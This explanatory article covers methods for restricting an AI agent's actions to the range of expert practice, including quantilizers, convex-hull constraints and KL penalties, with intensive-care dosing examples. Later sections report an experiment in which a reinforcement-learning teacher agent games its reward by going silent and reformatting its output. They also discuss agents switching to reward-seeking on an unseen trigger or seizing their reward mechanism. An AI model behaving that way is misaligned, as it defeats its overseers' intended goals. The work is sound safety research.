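# Using the spread of expert disagreement to bound an AI agent's permissible actions

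## What it means to bound an agent by the range of expert practice

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions to pursue a goal, and whoever deploys one must decide which actions it may take. One way is to limit the agent to the range of actions that qualified people take when they differ over the same case. The variation among those people is the expert spread, and the actions open to the agent in a given situation are its permissible set. Much of the work on this idea comes from medicine, especially intensive care, where doctors visibly disagree about how to treat the same patient and hospital computers log what each of them did.

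Futoma, Masood and Doshi-Velez (2020) stated the proposal most plainly in *Identifying Distinct, Effective Treatments for Acute Hypotension with SODA-RL*. They studied hypotension (dangerously low blood pressure), which doctors treat with intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Nobody has settled how much of each to give. They argued that the variation in what clinicians do "is likely to be safe" because clinicians tend to treat conservatively to avoid harm from the treatment itself. An agent that chooses within that variation should then be about as safe as the clinicians.

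Futoma and colleagues give two reasons for keeping an agent within the range of expert practice. First, if clinicians mostly choose among reasonable options, there is probably a good reason why they avoid the rest. Second, even if there is no such reason, the records cannot show what a treatment does when nobody has tried it. Futoma and colleagues therefore define a dangerous action as one that is unknown or rarely performed, which replaces danger with rarity, something a computer can count. The second reason holds however good or bad the doctors are, but the first can fail because it requires them to be right most of the time. The paper promises only that the options will be safe, or at least as safe as current practice. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, including Doshi-Velez, had warned a year earlier in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019) that badly used AI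 systems can replicate bad practices.

### The terms, with ten doctors

Suppose ten doctors see the same patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and each decides how much fluid to give in the next hour. They choose 250, 500, 500, 500, 750, 750, 1000, 1000, 1000 and 1500 mL.

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. "Give 500 mL to any patient like this one" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin between 500 and 1000". The behaviour policy is the policy of the people whose decisions are in the records, and researchers usually have to estimate it. Here the estimate is 10% for 250 mL, 30% for 500, 20% for 750, 30% for 1000 and 10% for 1500. A policy's support is the set of actions it gives a probability above zero, or above some chosen threshold. The ten doctors' support contains all five volumes, but a threshold of 15% reduces it to 500,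 750 and 1000 mL.

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a policy by trying actions and collecting rewards. A program can't experiment on patients this way, so offline reinforcement learning uses only recorded decisions and outcomes. For example, a program can use thousands of past intensive care stays to estimate which fluid volumes led to recovery. Sometimes no other data are available. *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) deals with children connected to a machine that takes over for failing hearts or lungs, and an international registry listed only 2,394 such treatments in 2021. Programs that learn from records tend to overrate actions that are scarce in the data. If only two patients received 3000 mL and both happened to live, the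 program may rate that volume too highly. This tendency is the technical reason for limiting the program's actions, separate from any respect for doctors.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For each action, the new policy's probability is multiplied by the natural logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, and the results are added up. A policy of always giving 500 mL has a divergence of ln(1/0.3), or 1.20 nats, from the ten doctors' choices. Always giving 1500 mL has a divergence of ln(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats. Always giving 1250 mL has an infinite divergence, because no doctor chose it.

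Designers use these quantities in two ways. A support constraint requires only that the new policy choose actions within the behaviour policy's support. A distribution constraint requires the new probabilities to stay close to the old ones, for instance by capping KL divergence. Under a support constraint with no threshold, the agent may give 1500 mL to every such patient, although only one doctor in ten would. A cap of 1.5 nats rules that out. Oddly, the same cap also blocks "always 750", which comes to 1.61 nats, while allowing "always 500" and "always 1000". This happens because 750 had one vote fewer and the formula treats the volumes as unrelated labels.

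### Four sets from the same ten answers

"Stay within what the experts do" sounds like a single instruction. There are at least four ways to carry it out.

| Rule for building the set | What the agent may give |
|---|---|
| Every action seen | 250, 500, 750, 1000 or 1500 mL |
| Actions that at least two doctors chose | 500, 750 or 1000 mL |
| The whole interval from lowest to highest | any volume from 250 to 1500 mL |
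| Actions all ten would accept, if each tolerates 250 mL either side of their own choice | nothing |

The interval contains 1250 mL, though nobody chose it. That seems harmless enough for a volume of fluid, since the effect of 1250 mL presumably lies between the effects of 1000 and 1500 mL. An interval would make no sense for a choice between operating and waiting, which has no halfway point.

The rule of unanimous acceptance permits no volume, because the doctor who chose 250 mL will go no higher than 500 and the one who chose 1500 will go no lower than 1250. Everyone's tolerance has to grow to 625 mL before all ten can accept the same volume, and the only one they can then accept is 875 mL, which again nobody picked. If the two outlying doctors are dropped and the tolerance stays at 250 mL, 750 mL suits all eight who remain. The same answers can therefore permit an agent any volume within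 a 1250 mL range, a choice of three doses, or no action at all, and the answers alone don't determine which construction is right.

Most published systems decide which actions to allow by how often clinicians take them. Futoma and colleagues allow an action if its estimated probability under the behaviour policy exceeds a threshold. Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, keep the *k* most frequent treatments for each type of patient. With *k* = 2, the ten doctors' choices yield 500 and 1000 mL, and the volume in the middle is excluded. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, write that the AI Clinician, a well-known program for dosing in sepsis, was limited to decisions that doctors made "relatively frequently". That phrase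 covered a wide range of frequencies. More than 5% of clinicians had taken the recommended action in 513 of the program's 750 patient states, but in the other 237, 5% or fewer had.

Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues count an action as supported if clinicians took it at least 5, 10 or 15 times in similar states, depending on the setting. Their agent takes unsupported actions as often as the clinicians did and gives the remaining probability to the supported action with the best estimated outcome. In the example of the ten doctors, with a minimum count of two, the agent would give 250 mL 10% of the time, 1500 mL 10% of the time, and whichever of 500, 750 and 1000 mL has the best estimated outcome the other 80%. The agent would therefore repeat any rare mistake in the record as often as the clinicians made it.

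The ten doctors are invented, but real doctors give similar answers. Jessen, Simonsen and colleagues (2022), in *Fluid management of emergency department patients with sepsis*, described a 55-year-old woman with suspected pneumonia and normal blood pressure to staff in five Danish emergency departments. Of the physicians, 46% would give her 1000 mL in the first hour, 37% would give 500 mL, 8% would give none, and a few would give up to 3000 mL. When the same woman had heart failure, one physician chose 4000 mL, more than any had chosen for her without it. That answer may have been a mistake, but a rule that accepts every observed action would still permit it for a patient whose heart can barely cope with extra fluid. Half of the responding physicians had worked in an emergency department for less than a year, so building the permissible set also requires deciding who counts as an expert.

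### Permission or warning

So far we have treated expert disagreement as permission to choose. Several volumes are reasonable, and the agent may give whichever it estimates is best. Futoma and colleagues also interpret disagreement this way, saying that a strategy that relies mainly on fluid and one that relies mainly on vasopressors may be equally effective for a given patient.

One can also read the same ten answers as a warning. Trained people gave volumes for one patient that differ sixfold, which suggests that nobody knows the right answer and that the agent should stop and ask a person. A separate line of research builds on this reading. In "learning to defer", which *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) summarises, a model chooses in each case between acting and handing over to a human. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026), on content moderation, sets out four responses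 to a contested case: decide automatically, decide but record the differing explanations, seek more context, or pass the case to a human. When opinions diverge, it generally favours seeking more context over immediate escalation, because the system may not yet have a stable picture of the case.

Doctors' own behaviour gives the warning some support. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) had 38 intensive care physicians prescribe fluid and vasopressors on a simulated ward. Doses varied widely even though everyone had the same information. Before seeing any AI recommendation, physicians wanted a senior colleague's view or a second opinion in 40% of trials. A hospital database records the dose a physician chose but usually not the physician's doubt about it. An agent that learns its limits from the doses alone is therefore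 allowed the same range of doses but doesn't learn to seek a second opinion.

The two readings differ most where the spread is widest, because the agent then has the most freedom if the spread is read as permission and none if it is read as a warning. Where all the experts agree, the agent may go ahead under either reading, so neither protects against a shared error, the part of the experts' departure from the best action that they have in common. Which reading fits a case depends on why the experts differ.

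### Where the spread comes from

Sometimes experts disagree because the answer is unknown. When Jessen and colleagues ran their survey, the international guideline on fluid for sepsis with low blood pressure was a weak recommendation based on low-quality evidence, and there was no international recommendation for patients with normal blood pressure. Of the physicians surveyed, 52% said they had based their fluid volumes on clinical judgment, and 13% said knowledge and evidence. Allowing an agent to make any of the common choices is defensible here in the limited sense that nobody can show any of them to be wrong, though this doesn't show that they are all correct.

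Experts can also agree on the facts but want different things. Two doctors may expect the same effects from a litre of fluid but disagree about how much risk to the lungs is worth taking to protect the kidneys. In research on how people label data, *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates what each person believes the right label to be from the error each makes in expressing it. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), over 30% of the examples in two human preference datasets contain disagreement, and pure error accounts for fewer than a quarter of those cases. If a spread in medical opinion comes from values, the patient is the obvious person to choose within it.

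Much apparent disagreement arises because the doctors were treating different patients and the record leaves out the difference. In the Danish answers, 8% of physicians gave the woman no fluid and 46% gave 1000 mL when her heart was healthy; when she had heart failure, the figures were 29% and 13%. If half of such patients in a database had heart failure and no column recorded it, roughly 19% of the pooled choices would be no fluid and 30% would be 1000 mL. An agent that requires 20% support would then be allowed to give a litre to a patient with heart failure, which only 13% of the physicians chose, but not to withhold fluid, which 29% chose. Futoma and colleagues concede that their own assumption of a sufficient record is probably unrealistic. Matsson and colleagues also state that variation among similar patients reflects differences in practice only if the record holds everything that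 influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

Habit is easier to spot because it varies with the doctor, not the patient. *Fluid resuscitation practice patterns in intensive care units of the USA* (Miller, Bunke and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey of 502 physicians on their first-choice fluid in sepsis. 5% albumin, a protein solution, was the choice of 17% of anaesthetists but only 4% of lung specialists. Clear guidance does not remove such differences. *Heterogeneity in Responding to Clinical Vignettes Depicting Sepsis* (Gad, Elgazar and Laudanski, 2025) describes how 83 intensive care clinicians responded to two written cases. The researchers could sort the clinicians into early treaters, minimalists and rapid escalators, although they had expected guidelines to produce uniform care.

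The spread also depends on what experts have just seen. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) found that suggesting a higher dose than doctors would otherwise give made their prescriptions more varied, while suggesting a lower dose made them less varied. Once an agent advises the doctors whose choices bound it, its advice partly determines that bound.

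Some of the spread is plain mistakes. In the same American survey, 6 to 10% of physicians picked an older type of hydroxyethyl starch, a synthetic fluid, as their first choice in sepsis, so a 5% threshold would have allowed an agent to use it. This was in 2015, two years after the US Food and Drug Administration had put its boxed warning on starches for increased deaths and severe kidney injury. (One of the survey's authors worked for Grifols, which makes the competing albumin, but the warning is public record.)

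How much each source of disagreement contributes is hard to measure. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes 60,896 judgments in which physicians graded chatbots' medical answers. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical ambiguity had no detectable effect. Consistent differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades, and most of the rest was specific to the case and unexplained. These results count against the assumption that experts differ mainly where medicine itself is uncertain, although they may not apply to treating patients, and most cases had only two graders.

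A rule that counts choices treats all these sources alike, so evidence for such a rule has to show both that the permissible set excludes harmful actions and that it contains a good one. A set can meet one condition and fail the other. The starch case fails the first, and the case of the patient with heart failure, for whom the set doesn't permit withholding fluid, fails the second. An empty set excludes every harmful action but doesn't help a patient with sepsis, who needs treatment within hours. Widening the set raises the chance of including a good action, but also of including a dangerous one. A designer can adjust this tradeoff by moving the threshold, but the set can only include actions that some expert took. If the best volume for the ten doctors' patient is 2000 mL, none of the four sets contains it.

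## Proofs that start from safe experts

A proof would be the most convincing way to show that a permissible set excludes harmful actions. Researchers have proved several results of this kind, each time assuming that the experts are safe in some exact sense and then deriving how much of that safety remains once an agent chooses for itself.

### Sampling from the experts' better-scoring choices

In 2016 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer. Its designer supplies a trusted distribution of actions, such as how often doctors choose each treatment, and a score that estimates how good each action is. Taylor assumed that the score would leave something out. *New paper*, MIRI's summary of the work, gives the example of a program told to win money on the stock market, with no instruction to avoid a crash. A program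 that maximizes such a score may pick the action where the omission matters most. A quantilizer instead ranks the actions by score, keeps the best-scoring fraction *q* of the distribution, and picks at random within it, in proportion to how often the experts take each action.

Suppose larger fluid volumes score higher and *q* is 0.2. In the earlier example, one of the ten doctors chose 1500 mL and three chose 1000 mL. The top-scoring fifth of their answers is one 1500 mL and one 1000 mL, so the quantilizer gives each volume half the time. It imitates the doctors if *q* is 1 and always gives 1500 mL if *q* is 0.1.

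To bound the quantilizer's expected harm, let D(a) be the experts' probability of taking action a, and Q(a) the quantilizer's. The quantilizer discards part of the experts' distribution and scales up the rest by 1/q, so Q(a) is at most D(a)/q for every action. (An action that straddles the cut-off gets less than that, and a discarded action gets zero.) Now let c(a) be the harm from action a that the score leaves out, and assume c(a) is never negative. The quantilizer's expected harm is the sum of Q(a)c(a) over all actions. That is at most the sum of D(a)c(a)/q, which is 1/q times the experts' expected harm. A quantilizer that samples from the top 10% therefore does at most 10 times the experts' expected harm, and one that samples from the top 1% does at most 100 times. The bound holds even if the designer doesn't know what the harm is or which actions cause it.

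The argument relies on the experts being safe only in its last step, because a multiple of their harm is reassuring only if that harm is small. If *q* = 0.1 and 1 expert in 1,000 would take a harmful action, the quantilizer chooses it at most 1 time in 100, however highly the score rates it. If 3 experts in 10 would take the action, the same formula gives an upper bound of 3, which does not limit a probability. If the score then ranks that action above everything else, the action fills the whole top tenth and the quantilizer chooses it every time.

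A quantilizer can end up always choosing a harmful action if the action's share of the experts' choices is at least *q*. Suppose a score overlooked kidney damage and so ranked the older starch highest. That starch was the first choice of 6 to 10% of physicians in the American survey, so a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would give it 60% of the time at the lower figure and always at the higher one. If every available action carries the same harm, the agent can neither avoid that harm nor multiply it. The factor of 1/*q* therefore applies only to harm that some of the experts' choices carry and others don't.

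Taylor also proved that no other method using the same information achieves a higher expected score with the same guarantee on harm. Suppose an agent takes some action *t* times as often as the experts do. Nobody knows which actions are harmful, so all the harm may come from that one, and then the agent's expected harm is *t* times theirs. To guarantee at most 1/q times the experts' expected harm, an agent must therefore take no action more than 1/q times as often as they do. Among the agents that meet this limit, the quantilizer has the highest expected score, because it gives the top-ranked actions as much probability as the limit allows. There is no guarantee for an action that no expert takes, since it could do unlimited harm without adding to the experts' average.

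This reasoning also covers the threshold rules that medical systems use. An agent that always takes the best-scoring action among those clinicians choose at least 5% of the time takes no action more than 20 times as often as they do. Its unlisted harm is therefore at most 20 times theirs. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.05 has the same guarantee and an expected score at least as high. This guarantee offers little reassurance when the harm is severe. If clinicians' choices cause one avoidable death per 1,000 patients, it allows up to 20 per 1,000.

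Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined the requirements on the experts more closely. Carey divides an action's true value into the stated score and a hidden part that the score omits. The demonstrations are "k-adequate" if the hidden part, averaged over what the demonstrators do, is no worse than −k. The idea is that a teacher may leave something out of the instructions as long as the demonstrations show it properly. Doctors who forget to include kidney damage in the score but avoid it in practice meet this condition with a small k. If they also damage kidneys routinely, k is large, which lowers the quantilizer's guaranteed value of its expected score minus k/q.

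That second situation seems quite likely in medicine. The people who write the score and the people whose decisions are in the records usually come from the same profession and learned from the same textbooks. Whatever the profession overlooks will tend to be missing from the score and wrong in the demonstrations, and the proof holds only if at least one of them is right.

The hidden part also mustn't be too good. Suppose nine in ten of the experts' choices each do one unit of good that the score omits, while the remaining tenth each do nine units of harm. The hidden effects cancel out on average, so the experts look perfectly adequate, with k = 0. But a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 may pick only the harmful tenth and lose nine units. Carey proves that if hidden benefits and hidden harms are both unlimited, only exact imitation of the experts keeps any guarantee. If the harms are limited but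 the benefits aren't, the best guarantee comes from either imitating the experts or maximizing the score, never from anything in between. Quantilizing is the right compromise when hidden harms can be large but hidden benefits can't.

One participant in an exchange on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, called training a quantilizer an open problem. Carey trained small quantilizers by imitating only the best-scoring demonstrations, but warned that the theorem applies to the trusted distribution itself, while a program has only samples from it. MIRI notes that Taylor also showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly over repeated decisions.

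### Mixing safe demonstrators

A quantilizer tolerates a few bad experts but passes on some of their harm. A stricter assumption about the experts makes it possible to prove that the agent breaks no safety limit. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, assume that every demonstrator obeys the same unwritten limits. The demonstrators may want different things. For example, drivers at a crossroads may turn in different directions and prefer different speeds, but all of them keep their distance and stay on the road.

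Lindner and colleagues describe each demonstrator by a list of features, such as speed or closeness to the next car, each added up over time with later moments counting for less. They assume that every limit is linear in these totals, meaning that a sum of the totals, each multiplied by a fixed weight, must not exceed a ceiling. The weights and the ceiling are unknown. The method allows the agent any policy whose totals are a weighted average of the demonstrators' totals. The set of all such averages is called the convex hull. For two demonstrators it is the line between them, for three it is a triangle, and for many it is a solid shape with some of the demonstrators at its corners.

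An invented example from intensive care shows why everything in the hull is safe. Team A averages 4 litres of fluid a day and no vasopressors. Team B averages 1 litre and 12 hours on vasopressors. Suppose each litre adds 3 points of strain on the patient, each hour of vasopressors adds 1, and the unknown ceiling is 15. Team A scores 12 and team B scores 15, so both comply. The policy halfway between them, with 2.5 litres and 6 hours, also complies because its score of 13.5 is halfway between theirs.

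The general proof uses the same sum. Demonstrator i gets weight λᵢ, where the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. Because the cost is linear, the cost of the mixed policy is the sum of λᵢ times each demonstrator's cost. None of those costs exceeds the limit, so their weighted average doesn't either. If there are several limits, the argument applies to each one separately.

This argument depends heavily on linearity. If the danger came from fluid and vasopressors together, so that strain was litres multiplied by hours, team A would score 0, team B would score 12, and the halfway policy would score 15. With a ceiling of 12, the halfway policy would be unsafe even though both teams were safe.

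Lindner and colleagues point out that when there are finitely many situations and actions, one can always make the costs linear by giving each situation-action pair its own feature. The hull then includes much less new behavior. The agent may treat half the patients as team A would and half as team B would, but it may not invent a middle course that neither team follows.

The safety limits also apply only to expected totals, so a policy that gives one patient in a hundred a very bad day can comply if the other 99 have easy ones. A limit on what may happen to any single patient would need a different proof.

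No larger set has the same guarantee. The demonstrations can't rule out that the hull's boundary is the true set of limits, because every demonstrator complies with those limits. If it is, every policy outside the hull breaks at least one of them. The ten doctors' answers lie along a single line, so their hull is the interval from 250 to 1500 mL. A dose of 1600 mL may well be safe, but the ten answers are equally consistent with a ceiling of 1500 mL. Only other information, such as patients' outcomes, can justify exceeding 1500 mL.

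The hull's usefulness depends on how boldly the demonstrators behave. Lindner and colleagues prove that it eventually includes the best safe policy if the demonstrators pursue varied goals and each does as well as the limits allow. If the true safe set has ten corners, then by their formula 459 such demonstrations are enough to reduce the chance of missing the best safe policy to 10%. Demonstrators who go right up to a limit therefore teach the most. Cautious doctors, whom Futoma and colleagues relied on for safety, would leave the hull small. Bolder doctors would enlarge it, but they are also more likely to cross a limit by mistake.

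A single unsafe demonstrator is enough to break the guarantee. Suppose the intensive care example also had a team C, whose strain of 21 exceeds the ceiling of 15. The hull would then contain team C's policy and every mixture of it with the others. A mixture with team A's policy, which scores 12, exceeds the ceiling once team C's share passes one third. If the agent's goal favours what team C does, the agent can adopt team C's policy outright.

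Recruiting 999 more safe teams wouldn't help. No mixture of safe teams reaches a strain of 21, so team C's policy would remain a corner of the convex hull, which doesn't depend on how many demonstrators share each policy. With the same teams, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would limit team C's policy to about 1 choice in 100. With the Danish answers, the single choice of 4000 mL would also have extended the interval to include every volume between it and the next-highest answer.

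If a designer deletes any corner that only one demonstrator supports, that demonstrator may be the only one who went safely to the true limit, and the convergence result relies on such people.

When all the experts are slightly wrong, the hull still keeps the agent from doing worse on any limit than the worst demonstrator. If every team exceeds the ceiling by at most one point, then by the same averaging argument, every policy in the hull exceeds it by at most one point too.

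In the experiments by Lindner and colleagues, programs moved around small grids and drove through a simulated crossroads. On the grids, copying the best demonstrator did exactly as well as using the hull until the researchers changed how the environment responded to actions. This is expected if the goal is linear in the same features, because the best point in a hull is then always one of its corners, and the corners are demonstrators. Once the environment changed, copying became unsafe, while the hull method stayed safe because it limits the results of actions rather than the actions themselves.

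At the crossroads, the method needed about 200 demonstrations to drive well. When it found no policy inside the hull, the car stood still. The researchers generated all the demonstrations under the correct limits, so these experiments don't test what happens when experts are unsafe. Lindner and colleagues list the need for safe demonstrations as a main limitation.

### Staying close to an imitation

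The designer rarely knows the experts' true behaviour. Lindner and colleagues can allow for this by recording each demonstrator many times, which keeps any overshoot within a chosen margin with high probability, though halving the margin takes four times as many recordings. The problem is harder when a program must predict what experts would do in situations that nobody recorded.

Developers of language models routinely use an imitation of people as the reference policy, in place of the people themselves. They first train a model to predict human text, then improve it by reinforcement learning while penalizing its KL divergence from the original model. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) analyzes a similar setting, in which agents learn from demonstrations while staying near a reference policy that may itself come from copying recorded behaviour.

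A limit on KL divergence is looser than a quantilizer's cap, even when the reference policy is perfect. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 always stays within ln(10), or 2.30 nats, of the experts. But an agent limited only to a KL divergence of 2.30 nats can take an action one time in five that the experts take once in a million. KL divergence is an average over the agent's actions, so it can stay low even when the agent greatly overuses one of them. The quantilizer could take that action at most once in 100,000 times.

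*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identifies a problem with the imitation itself. Suppose doctors never give 3000 mL, and an imitation of them gives it 1% of the time. The divergence of the doctors from the imitation is −ln(0.99), about 0.01 nats, so the imitation is excellent by the usual measure. An agent that copies the imitation exactly has zero divergence from it. Yet the agent's divergence from the doctors is infinite, even though the other two divergences are small, because it sometimes does what they never do. The usual training objective heavily penalizes an imitation for giving too little probability to what people do, but hardly penalizes it for giving a little probability to what they don't do.

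Even a 1% probability of giving 3000 mL matters, because a reinforcement learning agent could learn to give 3000 mL every time if that scored well, and its KL divergence from the imitation would be only ln(100), or 4.6 nats. A quantilizer built on the same imitation has the same weakness, since with *q* = 0.1 it could raise the 1% to 10%.

Cohen and colleagues argue that more data mostly won't fix this, using an idealized imitator called Solomonoff induction. The imitator gives every computer program that could describe the demonstrators a starting weight, which halves for each extra bit of length, and then shifts weight towards the programs that predict the demonstrators best.

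For any program that predicts the doctors well, and any event that has never happened, one can write a second program that behaves identically until the event occurs and then does whatever earns the highest score. Both programs fit every past record equally well, so the records give no reason to prefer one over the other. The second program is longer only by the instructions for recognizing the event and searching for a high-scoring course of action. The search instructions are short, even though the behaviour they produce may be very elaborate.

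If the additions took 20 bits, the imitator would give the switch roughly one millionth of its total weight. An agent would use at most 13.9 nats to make the switch certain. Real additions would probably take more than 20 bits, but the switch counts against the agent only once, however long the new behavior lasts.

Simple events that are absent from the data are easy to find. A hospital database that ends in December 2026 contains no decision made in 2027, and "the year is 2027" is a very simple condition. As more records are collected, some simple events stop being new, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The safe KL budget therefore hardly rises as the data accumulate. This is true even if the demonstrators would never do the harmful thing in any year.

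The argument holds only if a near-perfect score is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues have in mind capable agents that could, for example, seize control of the mechanism that computes their reward. A program that picks one of five fluid volumes has far less opportunity to do that. Solomonoff induction is also impossible to run on a real computer, and no hospital's model of its doctors resembles it closely. A rule that counts how often clinicians took each action in similar states partly avoids the problem, because an action with no records gets no support. But the rule would permit nothing in a truly new situation, and the usual solution is to have a model predict what clinicians would do, which brings the problem back.

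Replacing KL divergence with another common measure would not necessarily help either. Total variation distance measures how much probability has moved from some actions to others. Cohen and colleagues show that under a limit on this distance, the only actions that become more likely are the ones that maximize the score, even with a perfect imitation. If the limit lets an agent move 1% of the probability, the agent may put that 1% on something no expert would ever do. A finite KL limit at least rules out any action that has zero probability under the reference policy.

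### The silent teacher

To test whether anything like this happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral played the student. A separate program rated how positive the student's replies sounded, and the ratings were the agent's reward. Mixtral was also the teacher's reference policy, so an untrained teacher would write what Mixtral predicts a teacher would write. Each conversation was 256 tokens (words or fragments of words) long, and the agent's total KL budget for it was either 10 or 20 nats.

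The agents learned to say nothing, because the student tended to go silent when the teacher did, and an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The agents with 20 nats used much of their budget in the first few turns to switch to silence. After that, more silence was likely under Mixtral itself, so continuing used almost none of the budget. They also changed from double to single line spacing to fit more empty replies, and so more rewards, into the conversation. The agents with 10 nats couldn't force the pattern as reliably, but they used nearly all of their budget trying.

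The researchers then had another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compare pairs of conversations. Each cell below gives the share of comparisons that the first-named teacher won.

| Question | 20 nats against untrained | 10 nats against untrained | 20 nats against 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which teacher is better? | 11.3% | 15.3% | 17.7% |
| Which is more complex or unpredictable? | 4.0% | 29.0% | 14.3% |

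A budget of 10 nats is loose, because it allows an agent always to do something that the reference policy does about once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence, so they infer that the agent was within 10 nats of Mixtral but further than that from people, though they couldn't measure its distance from people. Mixtral learned from many kinds of text, presumably including broken and badly formatted transcripts, so part of the probability it gives to silence may come from accurately imitating those transcripts rather than teachers. The problem for a designer is much the same, because the agent still exploits behaviour that the trusted people would not show.

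The experiment was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little. It also leaves part of the theory untested. The theorem concerns behaviour that is simple to describe as "whatever maximizes reward", whereas silence is simple for a different reason. The runs do show that an agent can use some of its divergence budget early to switch to a simple pattern unlike the expert's, then continue it with little further divergence. Longer conversations with the same total budget had just as large a share of empty replies at 10 nats, and a larger share at 20, even though the average divergence per token was lower. A budget that looks tiny per decision can therefore be large enough for an agent to abandon expert-like behaviour permanently.

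### Giving each action its lowest plausible probability

Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of imitator as the reference policy, one that Cohen and two other researchers developed in 2022. This imitator keeps every model of the demonstrators that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remaining probability to ask a human for help.

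Here is how it would work with three plausible models of what doctors do for a certain patient.

| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 mL | 50% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| 1000 mL | 40% | 60% | 35% | 35% |
| 1500 mL | 10% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Ask a doctor | | | | 25% |

If any of the three models is correct, the imitator never assigns a volume more probability than the doctors do. An agent that stays within 10 nats of this imitator is also within 10 nats of the doctors, because lowering the reference probabilities can only increase the measured divergence. The imitator assigns zero probability to any action the doctors never take, so no finite limit on divergence allows the agent to take it. The switch to reward-seeking in 2027 also disappears, because one of the plausible models doesn't switch.

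The guarantee depends on the true model being among the plausible ones. The imitator ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the heavier models. If α is smaller than δ times the true model's starting weight, the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, if that starting weight was one in a million and the designer accepts a 1% risk, α must be below one in 100 million. An α this small keeps a large number of models in the set, and each extra model can only lower the minimums and make the agent ask more often.

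The agent asks for help less often over time. The 2022 work proved that if the agent's probability of asking is cubed at each decision, the sum of those cubes is finite, even over an unlimited future. The decline can still be slow. A probability that falls just faster than one over the cube root of the number of decisions would satisfy this bound, and would still be near 1% after a million decisions. In an unfamiliar case the agent may have no permitted action, which is tolerable only if someone is available to answer its request for help.

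Nobody can run the full method, because it involves searching through every possible program. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a collection of separately trained models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the collection covers every relevant possibility. Models with the same design and training data may all make the same wrong guess about a new situation, and the agent would then be allowed to act because they agree.

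The method treats disagreement among experts as permission and uncertainty about the experts as a warning. When doctors really do differ, every accurate model assigns some probability to each of their choices, and the agent may use any of them. The agent has to ask when the models differ about what doctors would do. It can't tell the two cases apart from a single estimated distribution, because a 5% chance of 1500 mL might mean that one doctor in 20 gives that amount or that the program's estimate is uncertain.

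But the imitator is pessimistic only about how well it predicts the demonstrators. Cohen and colleagues assume only that the demonstrators themselves avoid the particular outcomes the designer is worried about. If 6% of physicians would give starch and every model correctly predicts this, the pessimistic imitator gives it 6% too. An agent could then prescribe starch to every patient with a KL divergence from the imitator of ln(1/0.06), or 2.8 nats, and the guarantee that it remains close to real physicians would still hold.

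## A worked model of shared error and sequences of decisions

The guarantees above depend on how good the experts are. A small model shows how far an agent can go wrong when the experts err together. It covers actions on a scale, such as doses, and measures error as the distance from the best action.

Let expert *i* choose

xᵢ = a* + b + eᵢ

where a* is the best action, b is the shared error and eᵢ is that expert's individual deviation. The deviations average zero and have standard deviation s, so the experts' mean is a* + b. Let the permissible set be every action within z standard deviations of that mean, where the designer chooses z.

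The best action is |b| (the size of b, ignoring its sign) from the mean, so the set contains it only if |b| ≤ zs. Every permitted action is at most zs from the mean, and therefore at most |b| + zs from the best action.

The ten doctors' volumes have a mean of 775 mL and a standard deviation of about 362 mL. With z = 2, the set runs from 51 to 1,499 mL, which just excludes the 1,500 mL that one doctor chose. Suppose the best volume is 300 mL, so the shared error is 475 mL. The set contains 300 mL, but it also contains 1,499 mL, which is 1,199 mL too much. The table compares this with ten doctors who have the same mean but agree more closely.

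| Spread | z | Permissible set | Contains 300 mL? | Largest permitted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 362 | 2 | 51 to 1499 mL | Yes | 1,199 mL |
| s = 100 | 2 | 575 to 975 mL | No | 675 mL |
| s = 100 | 4.75 | 300 to 1250 mL | Only just | 950 mL |

Closer agreement among the doctors nearly halves the worst error the agent can make, but it also makes some error unavoidable. With s = 100 and z = 2, the agent must give at least 275 mL too much, even if it has worked out that 300 mL is best. Raising z to 4.75 would allow it to give 300 mL, but would also increase the worst error it could make. A designer would need to know b to choose that value of z, and can't work out b from the doctors' answers, because they would be the same if the best volume were 775 mL.

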